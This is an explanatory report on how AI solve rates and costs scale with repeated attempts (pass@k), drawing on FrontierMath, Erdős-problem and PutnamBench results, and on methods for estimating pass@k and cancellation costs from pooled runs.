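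The Beta distribution is thus a convenience, and many other distributions would give the same long-run curve. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that learning whether a problem has p = 0.25 or p = 0.75 barely helps predict results at high k. Those results depend on how many problems are nearly impossible, and these are also the problems where measuring p takes the most attempts.

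Schaeffer and colleagues report exponents that rise from 0.19 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.37 for the largest. Once few problems remain unsolved, halving the failures takes about 36 times as many attempts for the smallest model and 6.5 times as many for the largest.

The share of problems left unsolved does not follow a power law if p has a lower limit. If every problem in a set has p of at least 0.01, the unsolved share falls exponentially once k is well above 100. Something like this happened in the jailbreaking data with Llama 3 8B. The attacks succeeded on every request within the attempts allowed, so no group of nearly impossible requests slowed the decline, and the failure rate fell faster than any power law. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) covers an intermediate case, in which p can be arbitrarily small but problems with very small p are so rare that failures still fall faster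 than any power of k.

Even a power law that fits well cannot continue forever. A benchmark of 128 problems has a hardest solvable problem, and once k is far above 1/p for that problem, the curve must either drop exponentially or flatten out. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that power laws are still common because people who build benchmarks try to include a spread of difficulty, and because researchers are more likely to pay attention to results that show a tidy pattern. An exponent therefore describes one system on one set of problems, and there is no reason to expect the same exponent on a different set.

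### Levi's memorization model

The earlier *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) derives the same curve from a different starting point. It considers a model that has memorized the answer to every problem but sometimes fails to retrieve it. Each problem has its own probability of failed retrieval, which follows a Beta distribution. Because Levi's distribution describes failures and the one above describes successes, the two parameters swap places, and Levi's β corresponds to the parameter a above.

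Levi compared this formula with the curves that Brown and colleagues measured, and found that β was typically around 0.35, with the other parameter between 2 and 20. Those values imply an average single-attempt success rate of roughly 2% to 15%, excluding any problems the system can never solve.

The calculation uses only the spread of failure probabilities, so the good match is not evidence that language models work by retrieving memorized answers. Levi accepts that many other models would lead to the same behavior. The later theorem by Schaeffer and colleagues shows why, because any mechanism that leaves the right number of problems near p = 0 produces it.

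Levi offers a second account, in which all problems are equally hard but the attempts are correlated, so each new one counts for less. The i-th attempt counts as i^(−κ) of an independent one. With κ = 0.5, a hundred attempts are equivalent to about 19 independent ones. This formula also comes close to the measured curves at large k, so the shape of an average curve is not enough to tell which account is right.

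It is hard to see how runs that start fresh and share nothing could literally be correlated. But the two accounts are more similar than they look, because attempts at the same problem share the same p and so appear correlated when results from many problems are pooled. Levi found correlated errors in an experiment with a small image-generating model, after averaging over 400 pictures of clothing. If some pictures were harder to reproduce than others, that alone could explain the correlation.

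The exponent can also change with training. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) analyzes a simplified form of fine-tuning in which more training data raises the exponent, making repeated attempts more productive, until the exponent reaches a limit set by the problems themselves.

### Problems with no chance at all

If p follows a Beta distribution, no problem has p exactly equal to 0, so enough attempts would solve every problem. In practice, some problems are impossible for a given set-up. For example, a Lean statement that is false because of a typo has no proof. A model will also fail, however many attempts it makes, if the shortest proof it could write exceeds the budget for each attempt.

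If a share z of the problems has p = 0, pass@k can never exceed 1 − z. Levi's 2024 formula allows for this ceiling by multiplying the whole curve by a constant. Schaeffer and colleagues' proof of the converse assumes that no problem has p = 0. When there is a ceiling, the power law applies to the gap between pass@k and 1 − z.

The ceiling is hard to estimate from data. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), which studies reasoning broken into steps, warns that the share of cases unsolved after 32 attempts does not establish the share that are unsolvable. In the earlier example, ten problems have p = 0.5 and ten have p = 0.01. Ten attempts at each problem would solve 10.9 problems on average, compared with 10.0 if the ten hard problems were impossible. Even if the hard problems are solvable, there is a 37% chance that all hundred attempts at them will fail, and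 the results would then be indistinguishable from those for impossible problems. At $100 per attempt, those hundred failures would cost $10,000. With a hundred attempts per problem, however, the expected solve rate is 82% if the hard problems are solvable and 50% if they are impossible.

Repeated failures lower the upper limit on p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, but never to zero. If all n attempts fail, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for p is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large. After ten failures, the limit is 26%. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) calculates a limit of about 0.037% after 8,192 failures. If p were 0.01%, there would be a 44% chance that all 8,192 attempts failed, but 30,000 attempts would probably solve the problem.

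A list of "unsolvable" problems therefore depends partly on luck. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) examines 265 problems that a model had failed on all of 256 attempts. After further training, the model solved 70 of them at least once in another 256 attempts each. Of those 70, 43 were solved only once, which is weak evidence that training had changed anything. A problem with a 1/256 chance of success per attempt has a 37% chance of no successes in 256 attempts, so it can look impossible in one test and solvable in the next.

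### What failures reveal about a single problem

The rule that the tenth attempt is as likely to succeed as the first assumes that p is known, and for an open problem nobody knows it. Suppose someone picks a problem at random from the set in which half the problems have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.01, without knowing which kind it is. The first attempt has a 25.5% chance of success. If it fails, the problem is more likely to be a hard one, and the chance for the second attempt drops to 17.4%. After ten failures, the next attempt has about a 1.1% chance.

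These figures match those in the table of unsolved problems because a problem still unsolved after ten attempts is a random member of the pool of such problems. Failed attempts don't change p, the problem's chance of being solved on each attempt, but they lower the best estimate of it. Diminishing returns per dollar therefore apply to a single problem too, unless its difficulty is known in advance.

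If the starting belief about p is a Beta(a, b) distribution, the estimated chance that the next attempt succeeds after n failures is a/(a + b + n). Someone who starts by treating every value of p as equally likely would estimate 50% before the first attempt, 33% after one failure and 10% after eight. Now suppose a problem is equally likely to be impossible (p = 0) or to have p = 0.1. The first attempt has a 5% chance of success. After 20 failures, there is only an 11% chance that the problem is solvable, and the next attempt has about a 1% chance of success.

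How much a failure should lower the estimate of p depends on the starting belief. Someone with good reason to think p is between 0.15 and 0.25 would learn little from ten failures. On a benchmark, results on the other problems provide a reasonable starting belief. Few problems are closely comparable to a famous open problem, so two careful people could see the same ten failures and disagree about whether to pay for an eleventh attempt.

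## What measured curves show on hard problems

Researchers have measured how solve rates rise with repeated attempts on problems ranging from school arithmetic to open conjectures. They can make thousands of attempts per problem and plot the whole curve when each attempt costs less than a cent. At hundreds of dollars per attempt, they may have only three or four per problem, so one or two extra solves can noticeably change the curve.

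### Large Language Monkeys

In 2024 Brown and colleagues made up to 10,000 attempts per problem with two Llama 3 models. The problems came from school mathematics, competition mathematics (some of it in Lean) and programming contests. They also ran a DeepSeek model on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs in open-source software. They limited it to 250 attempts per bug to save money. Its solve rate rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

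Some of the weakest models improved by the largest factors. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of the programming contest problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. Pythia-160M, an even smaller model, went from 0.27% to 57% on competition mathematics. But no Pythia model solved any of the programming contest problems in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because their training included less code.

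Within a family of models, the curves had similar shapes when plotted against the logarithm of the number of attempts, and differed mainly in where they began to rise. A weaker model therefore needed roughly a fixed multiple of the attempts that a stronger model in the same family needed to reach the same solve rate.

Repeating a cheap model could also cost less than running an expensive one once. Five attempts per bug with DeepSeek solved 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80 in total. One attempt per bug with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. The advantage of the cheaper model varied by task. For the same amount of computation, the smaller Llama model did better than the larger one on all three sets of mathematics problems, but the larger one nearly always did better on programming contests.

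Faulty problems distorted some results. On 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite bugs, the tests could pass a solution on one run and fail it on the next, although leaving those bugs out gave similar curves. For 35 of the 122 programming problems that came with correct Python solutions, the tests rejected at least one of those solutions. The larger Llama model solved every school mathematics problem but one within 10,000 attempts, and its curve levelled off just below 100% because the answer key for that one was wrong.

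### Epoch AI's 32 runs of GPT-5

A plateau well below 100% is harder to interpret. FrontierMath is a set of original problems written by mathematicians for the research institute Epoch AI. The answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so a model is very unlikely to guess one. Tiers 1 to 3 range from hard undergraduate problems to early research, and Tier 4, added in 2025, is harder still. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in the first three tiers.

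| Runs | Solved at least once | Solve rate | Gain from doubling the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% | |
| 2 | 101 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 114 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 123 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 130 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 134 | 46% | 1.5 points |

The first doubling of the number of runs added 5.4 points to the solve rate, and each later doubling added about one point less than the one before. At a constant 5.4 points per doubling, 32 runs would have solved 56% of the problems. If the gains kept shrinking at the same rate, the next doubling would add half a point and later ones nothing, so Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 would never get past 50%.

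To test this guess, Epoch picked ten of the unsolved problems at random and made 100 more attempts at each. All 1,000 failed. Evidently, GPT-5 could solve few of the unsolved problems even a few percent of the time, but the test could easily have missed much lower success rates. In Epoch's example, a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, so it succeeds only about once in 1,000 attempts. Epoch accepts that the curve might keep rising very slowly.

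Adding other models extended the list of solved problems. Epoch pooled GPT-5's 32 runs with 95 more by various models, and together these runs solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. GPT-5's 32 runs contributed only one problem that no other run had solved. Sixteen runs of ChatGPT Agent contributed 14, probably because it was the only system in the pool that could search the web, while doubling GPT-5's runs from 16 to 32 had added four. Epoch estimated that with further runs of every model in the pool, the share of problems solved would level off below 70%. Allowing for faults in up to 10% of the problems, that left about 20% that were sound but that these models would not solve.

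### What happened to the plateau

Newer models soon passed the 46% that GPT-5 reached in 32 runs. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, scored 50% on the same three tiers.

Progress on Tier 4 was faster. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched it in July 2025, according to henry (2026) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, written for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. GPT-5 Pro then solved six of the 48 private problems in each of two runs, and eight across both. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* counted nine problems that at least one model had solved by then. With GPT-5.4 that count rose to 20. Ten runs of GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting solved 38% of the tier.

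Meanwhile, the problems turned out to be much less reliable than Epoch had assumed. OpenAI found more errors than expected while testing its models, and Epoch began an audit. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 screened the problems for possible errors, and mathematicians then reviewed them one by one. Epoch released the revised version on June 12, 2026. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338 problems, 43 of them in Tier 4.

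GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% on the revised Tier 4 and Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems. It also solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, so models have now solved every problem in the tier at least once. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has seen many of the problems, but this access cannot explain much of the score, because Epoch had withheld 20 of the original 48 private problems from the company and Astra missed only one.

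GPT-5's plateau therefore applied only to GPT-5 on one version of the benchmark. Another 32 runs would probably have added very little, but the plateau did not show what the next models could do. Some of the 156 problems that GPT-5 never solved may also have had wrong answer keys, so correct solutions to them would have been marked wrong. It is hard to say how many, because an error in a problem does not always make it unsolvable. The jump on Tier 4 from 38% to 97.6% also partly reflects corrected problems as well as better models.

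### FrontierMath Erdős

Until recently, few solve rates were available for open problems because AI companies announced their successes without saying how many problems they had tried or what the attempts had cost. Adamczewski and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős to provide this information. Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the ones he considered most difficult and interesting from the 652 still open there. A problem qualified only if a human's solution to it would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The list contains 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026.

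The system had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with no human help or internet access. It had a computer algebra program and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. Each of five models made one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, while GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Two solves in 340 attempts is a low rate, though requiring a Lean proof may have hidden some mathematical success. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an AI solution to another Erdős problem, which took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Most of the extra length came from a known result that Lean's library lacked.

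Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra outside the benchmark. Many had larger budgets, the agent's set-up varied, and some problems received more attempts than others. The record for each problem, including the benchmark run, is as follows.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 (disproved) | 6 of 6 | $47, $84, $150, $183, $218, $271 |
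| 126 (proved) | 4 of 4 | $154, $194, $247, $249 |
| 1 (disproved) | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 |
| 548 (proved) | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 (proved) | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

Seven more unsolved problems fall outside the count of 56, which covers only those with between two and five completed attempts.

Differences in difficulty between the problems explain most of these results. Fourteen of the 192 attempts in the table succeeded, or about 7%. If every attempt had that chance of success, the probability of solving problem 74 six times out of six would be about 1 in 7 million. Astra solved two of the problems almost every time and three some of the time, and it never solved the rest.

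The 56 unsolved problems may include some that it could solve. A problem with a one-in-three chance per attempt fails three times in a row 30% of the time, so another problem like 548 or 571 could easily be among them. Five such problems are unlikely, because the chance that all 15 attempts would fail is only 0.2%.

On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74, and three among the four proofs of problem 126. Problem 126 is about how many different primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of n whole numbers. The three arguments prove that this number grows at least as fast as n^(1/8), n^(1/3) and n^(1/2), respectively. Any of these settles the conjecture, but the last is a much stronger theorem. A solve rate counts only the first success on a problem, so it misses such improvements.

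### What the extra solutions cost

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total. Adamczewski and Bloom put the cost of the benchmark run at roughly $20,000, assuming every attempt had stopped at $300.

| | Spending | Problems solved | Cost per problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark run | $20,000 | 2 | $10,000 |
| Everything | $220,000 | 5 | $44,000 |
| Difference | $200,000 | 3 | $67,000 |

The last row is the marginal cost, the price of each extra solution. It is nearly seven times the average cost in the benchmark run, and the true figure may be higher. Corrected for the pricing error described earlier, the benchmark run cost about $37,000, and it included a disproof of problem 1 that Adamczewski and Bloom left out of the score. If that disproof counts, the run solved three problems at about $12,000 each, and the remaining $183,000 paid for two more at about $92,000 each.

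The 14 successful attempts cost $4,566 in total, about 2% of the spending, and the rest went on failed attempts. The eight repeat solutions to problems 74 and 126 cost about $1,300, so they account for little of the marginal cost.

These figures do not form a single curve of solve rate against attempts, because the budgets changed during the experiment. All ten successes on problems 74 and 126 cost less than $300, and all four successes on the other three problems cost more. This suggests that further $300 attempts would have solved only the same two problems, and that the other three required longer attempts. Three of the five problems also needed some luck, since Astra failed at least once on each. The experiment cannot separate the effect of longer attempts from the effect of more attempts, and Adamczewski and Bloom call for a systematic study of both.

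Extra solutions can be expensive on easier research problems too. First Proof (2026), which tests AI systems on research problems with short known proofs, had human experts grade solutions to ten problems in October. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, a harness that uses Astra as its base model, solved nine for $1,888, or about $210 each. The two extra solutions cost about $930 each, compared with about $5 for each of Astra's seven. That might still be a good price for a theorem someone needs. Spending more did not make up for a less capable model, since a system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 cost about $2,000 and solved none of the problems.

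### Later solutions to the Erdős problems

The 172 failures soon proved a poor guide to which problems AI could solve. Epoch AI's list on the benchmark's page showed 17 of the 68 problems solved by October 29, 2026, 12 more than Astra had solved. Even if those 12 include all seven problems outside the count of 56, at least five of the 56 had been solved within two months. Many of the new solutions came from a single release by OpenAI, whose *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits an internal frontier model.

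These solutions do not add points to the benchmark's curve, because OpenAI did not use the same budget or protocol. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted results on 372 of the about 4,000 problems the model tried, or roughly 9%. They very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If that covers only successes, and each failure used as much computation as a success, the cost per result would be nearer $1,100 to $11,000.

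### Longer attempts, repeated answers and separate attempts

The Erdős experiment changed the number and length of attempts at the same time. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Working mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, they ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks with the same simple harness. They made ten attempts at each task and let the model submit many answers within an attempt. In half of the attempts the harness reported whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it only confirmed receipt.

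The team measured three kinds of gain. First, they raised the token limit on an attempt from the level evaluators typically use to a higher one. Second, they compared the model's first answer with the best of all its answers in the attempt. Third, they compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones with the same total number of tokens. The table gives each gain in percentage points, averaged over the models.

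| Benchmark | Change in token limit | Longer attempt | More answers per attempt | Ten short attempts instead of one long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench (computing tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
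| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

The gains overlap, so they cannot be added together. A longer attempt, for example, also leaves room for more answers.

The gains from longer attempts are not directly comparable, because the limit rose tenfold for FrontierMath but by only 37% for TerminalBench. Scaled to a tenfold increase, scores rose by about 9 points on TerminalBench and 11.7 on FrontierMath. SWE-Bench Pro gained about 1 point and HealthBench almost nothing. McFadyen and colleagues found that all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the highest limit, so the small gain in the table does not mean they had reached a ceiling.

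Submitting more answers helped on every benchmark, but the number worth submitting varied. On FrontierMath, the first three answers brought 90% of the gain, and after that the models mostly repeated themselves. On Humanity's Last Exam, reaching 90% took 12 or 13 answers. Telling the models which answers were wrong mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where extra answers added 25.2 points with that information and 9.3 without it. Even the lower figure is generous, because an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the model couldn't tell which one.

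Splitting the budget into separate attempts worked best on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, where the model only has to write an answer, without tools. On FrontierMath, ten attempts overtook a single attempt only when the total budget reached 9 to 10 million tokens, about a million per attempt. With smaller budgets, the attempts apparently ended before the model could get far enough. This fits the results on the Erdős problems, where three of the five solutions cost more than $300.

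Newer models made better use of long attempts. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving as the limit rose. At the highest budget, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. The newer models solved more FrontierMath problems, and did so more consistently, but did not clearly use fewer tokens on the problems they solved.

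A benchmark with a fixed budget can understate a new model's ability more than an old one's. This matters for FrontierMath because Epoch's standard harness stops an attempt at one million tokens. The models that McFadyen and colleagues tested gained another 11.7 points on average when allowed to go beyond that level. The size of that gain is uncertain because they used only 12 FrontierMath problems and the gain varied widely between models. The newer models may also have seen some of the problems in training, since the benchmark has a public set.

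The team also reanalysed tests of hacking ability, where too small a budget could make a dangerous model look safe. On 71 exercises in which the model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text, the scores of all ten models they examined were still rising at the limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. The models' scores at that limit are lower bounds on what an attacker with more money could get from them.

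## Estimating pass@k and its cost from a limited number of runs

It is better to estimate pass@10 from a pool of more than ten attempts at a problem, each run to completion, than from exactly ten, which show only whether at least one succeeded. A pool of n attempts gives an estimate of pass@k for every k from 1 to n. If the harness also logged spending over time, the same pool gives an estimate of what k attempts would cost.

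### The subset estimator

Suppose c of the n attempts succeed. Chen and colleagues estimate pass@k as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k attempts from the pool, and C(n − c, k) of those picks contain only failures. The ratio is therefore the chance that a random subset of k attempts misses every success, as *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, and one minus the ratio is the chance that the subset contains at least one. With five attempts and two successes, for example, there are ten possible pairs. Three of them contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 70%.

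The estimator is unbiased, which means that it would be right on average if someone repeated the whole experiment many times. Any particular k attempts, such as the first k, include a success with probability exactly pass@k because the attempts are independent. The estimator is the fraction of all subsets of size k that include a success, so its expected value is also pass@k. The subsets overlap, but this doesn't change the expected value.

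Suppose an agent solves a problem in 7 of 100 attempts. The table compares the subset estimate with the "plug-in" estimate, which substitutes the observed success rate of 7% for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| k | Subset estimate | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 3 | 19.7% | 19.6% |
| 10 | 53.3% | 51.6% |
| 30 | 92.5% | 88.7% |
| 94 | 100% | 99.9% |

The last row shows a limit of the subset method. Only 93 attempts failed, so every subset of 94 or more includes a success, and the estimate is exactly 100%. But if the true chance of success is 7% per attempt, 94 fresh attempts would all fail about one time in 900. When a pool has no successes, the estimate is zero for every k, even if the problem is solvable.

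When k equals n, the only subset is the whole pool, so the estimate for a problem is either 0% or 100%, as with the obvious method. Chen and colleagues therefore drew 200 samples per problem to estimate pass@k up to k = 100. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a paper on a newer type of language model, recommends a pool of at least two to four times k attempts. This advice rests on a worst-case calculation for whole benchmarks, where errors on different problems partly cancel. For a set of 974 programming problems, the 95% margin of error was 1.4 or 2.0 percentage points, depending on the setting. For a single problem, the same margins would be about 31 times as wide, or 44 and 62 points, so the rule offers little assurance to anyone studying one open conjecture.

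The binomial coefficients become unwieldy in large pools: C(200, 100) has 59 digits. Chen and colleagues avoid them by simplifying the ratio and multiplying it out term by term. One way to write the product is

(n − c)/n × (n − c − 1)/(n − 1) × …, with k factors.

This is the chance that attempts drawn from the pool without replacement are all failures.

A similar method can estimate the best score that k attempts would produce when attempts receive a score instead of a pass or fail. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* sorts the scores, weights each one by the chance that it is the highest in a random subset of k attempts, and adds the weighted scores.

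### Why the plug-in formula is biased

The plug-in formula also describes drawing k attempts from the pool, but with each attempt put back before the next draw, so the same failure can be counted as two separate attempts. With a pool of one success and one failure, the subset estimate of pass@2 is 100%, because the only possible pair includes the success. The plug-in estimate is 75%, because both draws land on the failure a quarter of the time.

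The bias can also be explained by the shape of (1 − p)^k, the chance that all k attempts fail. This function is convex, meaning its graph curves upward, so underestimating the success rate p raises the result more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. Random errors in the observed rate therefore raise the estimated chance of total failure on average, which lowers the estimate of pass@k. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* uses the same argument for the chance that all k attempts succeed.

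The bias can be large when the pool is small. If p is 10%, the true pass@10 is 65%, but the plug-in estimate from a pool of ten attempts averages only 49%. About a third of such pools contain no success and give an estimate of zero, and the estimates from the other pools are not high enough to offset these zeros. With a hundred attempts and k = 10, the gap is only one or two percentage points, as in the table above.

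### How the AlphaProof Nexus study grouped its attempts

Tsoukalas and colleagues used a different method to compare four versions of AlphaProof Nexus on the nine Erdős problems that the full version had already solved. For each problem, their pools held 100 attempts by each of the two versions whose subagents work alone and ten by each of the two whose subagents share draft proofs. Each attempt was limited to 48 hours.

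The team then estimated how the simpler versions would do with K subagents running in parallel. They split the 100 attempts into separate groups and counted a group as successful if any attempt in it had found a proof. The solve rate was the share of groups that succeeded. The cost of a successful group was the total its members had spent by the time of its earliest proof. This imitates how the basic agent works, since it terminates every other subagent as soon as one finds a proof.

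The paper is inconsistent about the size of the groups. The main text gives it as 100/K, while the caption to the main plot describes K as the number of attempts grouped together. The values of K are 1, 3, 6 and 10. For K = 10 the two readings agree, but for K = 1 the main text would put all 100 attempts in one group, and the solve rate could only be 0% or 100%. The results settle the question. According to Moalla and colleagues, the basic agent's published rates average 36% over six problems at K = 1 and 82% at K = 10. Success becomes more likely as K grows, so K must be the group size. (Since 100 is not a multiple of 3 or 6, groups of those sizes leave one and four attempts over.)

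The plots have error bars for the two simpler versions but not for the two that share drafts, which Tsoukalas and colleagues attribute to the cost of running them. This difference can mislead, because at K = 10 each version's rate comes from ten independent trials, which are groups for the simpler versions and single attempts for the draft-sharing ones. If the true rate is 50%, each has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of about 16 points.

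### Subsets compared with separate groups

Return to the agent with 7 successes in 100 attempts. Ten separate groups of ten can only give a multiple of 10%, and which multiple depends on how the successes happen to fall. If all seven land in different groups, the estimate of pass@10 is 70%. If two of them share a group, it is 60%. Here are the chances if someone forms the groups at random:

| Groups with a success | Estimate of pass@10 | Chance |
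|---|---|---|
| 7 | 70% | 7.5% |
| 6 | 60% | 35.4% |
| 5 | 50% | 41.3% |
| 4 | 40% | 14.4% |
| 3 or fewer | 30% or less | 1.4% |

The average over all possible groupings is 53.3%, exactly the subset estimate. The subset method in effect computes this average, so its result doesn't depend on how the attempts happen to be grouped. It still depends on chance in the attempts themselves, because another hundred might produce four successes or eleven.

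Estimates from separate groups are therefore noisier. If the true chance of success is 7%, the standard error of the pass@10 estimate is 15.8 points with ten groups and 13.5 points with subsets of the same 100 attempts. Grouping is less precise because it ignores every success after the first in a group. To match the subset method, it would need about 37% more attempts, which would add $3,700 at $100 per attempt. The two methods give the same estimate when k = 1 or when the pool contains only one success, because no group can then contain a second success.

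One advantage of separate groups is that they are independent, so their errors are easy to calculate. Subsets are not independent, because they reuse the same results. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten attempts from a hundred, and treating them as 17 trillion separate trials would make the estimate look almost perfectly precise. Moalla and colleagues give a similar warning about their own subsets.

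The subset method is most useful in cases like their study. They ran h1 sixteen times on each of six Erdős problems and estimated pass@k for k up to 10. Sixteen attempts make only one separate group of ten, but they contain 8,008 different subsets of ten.

### When the other attempts stop

The number of successes is enough to estimate pass@k. The cost also depends on when each success occurred, how much the other attempts had cost by then, and the rule for stopping them.

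Suppose two attempts run in parallel. Attempt X costs $30 an hour and finds a proof after two hours, for $60. Attempt Y costs $10 an hour and would find one after five hours, for $50.

- With cancellation at equal time, both stop when the first proof appears, at two hours. X has spent $60 and Y has spent $20, for a total of $80.
- With cancellation at equal dollars, both stop when they have spent as much as the cheapest proof cost. That is Y's proof, at $50, so the total is $100.

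The winning attempt can also differ between the two rules, and equal time isn't always cheaper. If Y's partner cost $30 an hour for four hours and then failed, Y would finish first under either rule. The total would be $170 at equal time, because the partner would already have spent its full $120, and $100 at equal dollars. The rules give the same total whenever all attempts spend at the same steady rate.

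Equal time is closer to what a parallel system would cost, but it requires a record of each attempt's spending over time. Tsoukalas and colleagues use it for their groups, and Moalla and colleagues use it for the Erdős problems. The latter measure active time, which excludes interruptions, so that an attempt doesn't look slow because it waited overnight for a server to recover.

A comparison at equal dollars requires only the final cost of each attempt. So does estimating the cost of running attempts one after another until one succeeds, which is usually cheaper but slower than running them at once. In the example of X and Y, both attempts succeed, so the search stops after the first one and costs $55 on average. With 7 successes in a pool of 100 and a limit of ten attempts, the search would stop after 7.3 attempts on average. If every attempt costs $100, that is about $730, compared with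 $1,000 for all ten.

Tsoukalas and colleagues report only cost given success, so Moalla and colleagues could compare h1 with AlphaProof Nexus only on that measure. They also calculated mean spend for h1. Single h1 attempts on five of the Erdős problems had a solve rate of 82.5%, a cost given success of $121 and a mean spend of $138.

Averaging cost over several problems also requires choosing whether to weight successful groups or problems equally. Suppose an easy problem has 90 successful groups at $10 each and a hard one has 10 at $500 each. The average cost is $59 if each successful group counts equally, but $255 if each problem does. Moalla and colleagues weight problems equally, for both cost and solve rate, so that easy problems do not dominate.

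### The PutnamBench calculation

Moalla and colleagues used equal dollar budgets for PutnamBench. With GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 of the 672 problems in one attempt each, at an average of $9.17 per problem. They then made eight more attempts at each of the two remaining problems. Seven of the eight succeeded on the first problem, and one of the eight on the second.

To estimate what these attempts would have cost with cancellation, they calculated, for each problem i,

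Σ_j min(c_ij, s_i),

where c_ij is the final cost of attempt j and s_i is the cost of the cheapest successful attempt. An attempt that cost less than s_i counts in full, and the formula cuts every other attempt off at s_i. The two problems came to $5,839 in total. Added to the original run and divided by 672, this gives the $17.86 per problem mentioned earlier. Without cancellation, the sixteen attempts cost $7,939, which gives the $20.99.

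The lower figure assumes that all attempts spend at the same rate. Under either rule, two of the 672 problems account for around half of the total cost.

Both figures also depend on one lucky success. The subset estimate of pass@8 for the harder problem is 100% only because one of the pool's eight attempts worked. If each attempt really has a one-in-eight chance of success, eight fresh attempts would all fail 34% of the time. With no proof to trigger cancellation, a team repeating the exercise could then pay the full price and still solve only 671 problems.

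### What breaks the estimates

All these calculations assume that the pool contains a fixed number of independent attempts made under the same conditions. Several common practices violate that assumption, and some leave no sign of it in the published result.

The ten subagents in one attempt by the full version of AlphaProof Nexus work from shared drafts, so an evaluator cannot count them as ten separate attempts. Whole attempts can still be pooled if no information passes between them. The subagents also share a cache of smaller results that AlphaProof has already proved or disproved. If that cache carried over between attempts, later attempts would have an advantage, and the pool would overstate how often a first attempt succeeds.

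Estimating how much cancellation would save requires a pool of attempts that were all allowed to finish. If a harness stops nine attempts because the tenth found a proof, no one knows whether the nine would have succeeded. Counting them as failures makes the estimated success rate too low, and leaving them out makes it too high. Measuring a system this way therefore costs more than using it with cancellation.

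**Crashed runs.** Suppose 20 of the 93 failures in the earlier example were crashes. Leaving them out turns 7 successes in 100 into 7 in 80, and the estimate of pass@10 rises from 53% to 62%. Leaving them out would be reasonable if the crashes had nothing to do with the problem, like the expired credential that stopped some of Lwin's tasks before they began. But hard problems can cause crashes, for instance by leading a model to write proofs that take Lean too long to check. All sixteen of h1's attempts at Erdős problem 125 ended in Lean timeouts. Moalla and colleagues count them as failures, which gives a pass@1 of 68.75% over the six problems, compared with 82.5% if problem 125 is left out.

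When an outage at the model provider or on the computing cluster interrupts a run, h1 can resume it from its saved state. The resumed run still counts as the same attempt. Counting it as a new one would wrongly record the interruption as a failed attempt and treat the resumed run as if it had started from scratch.

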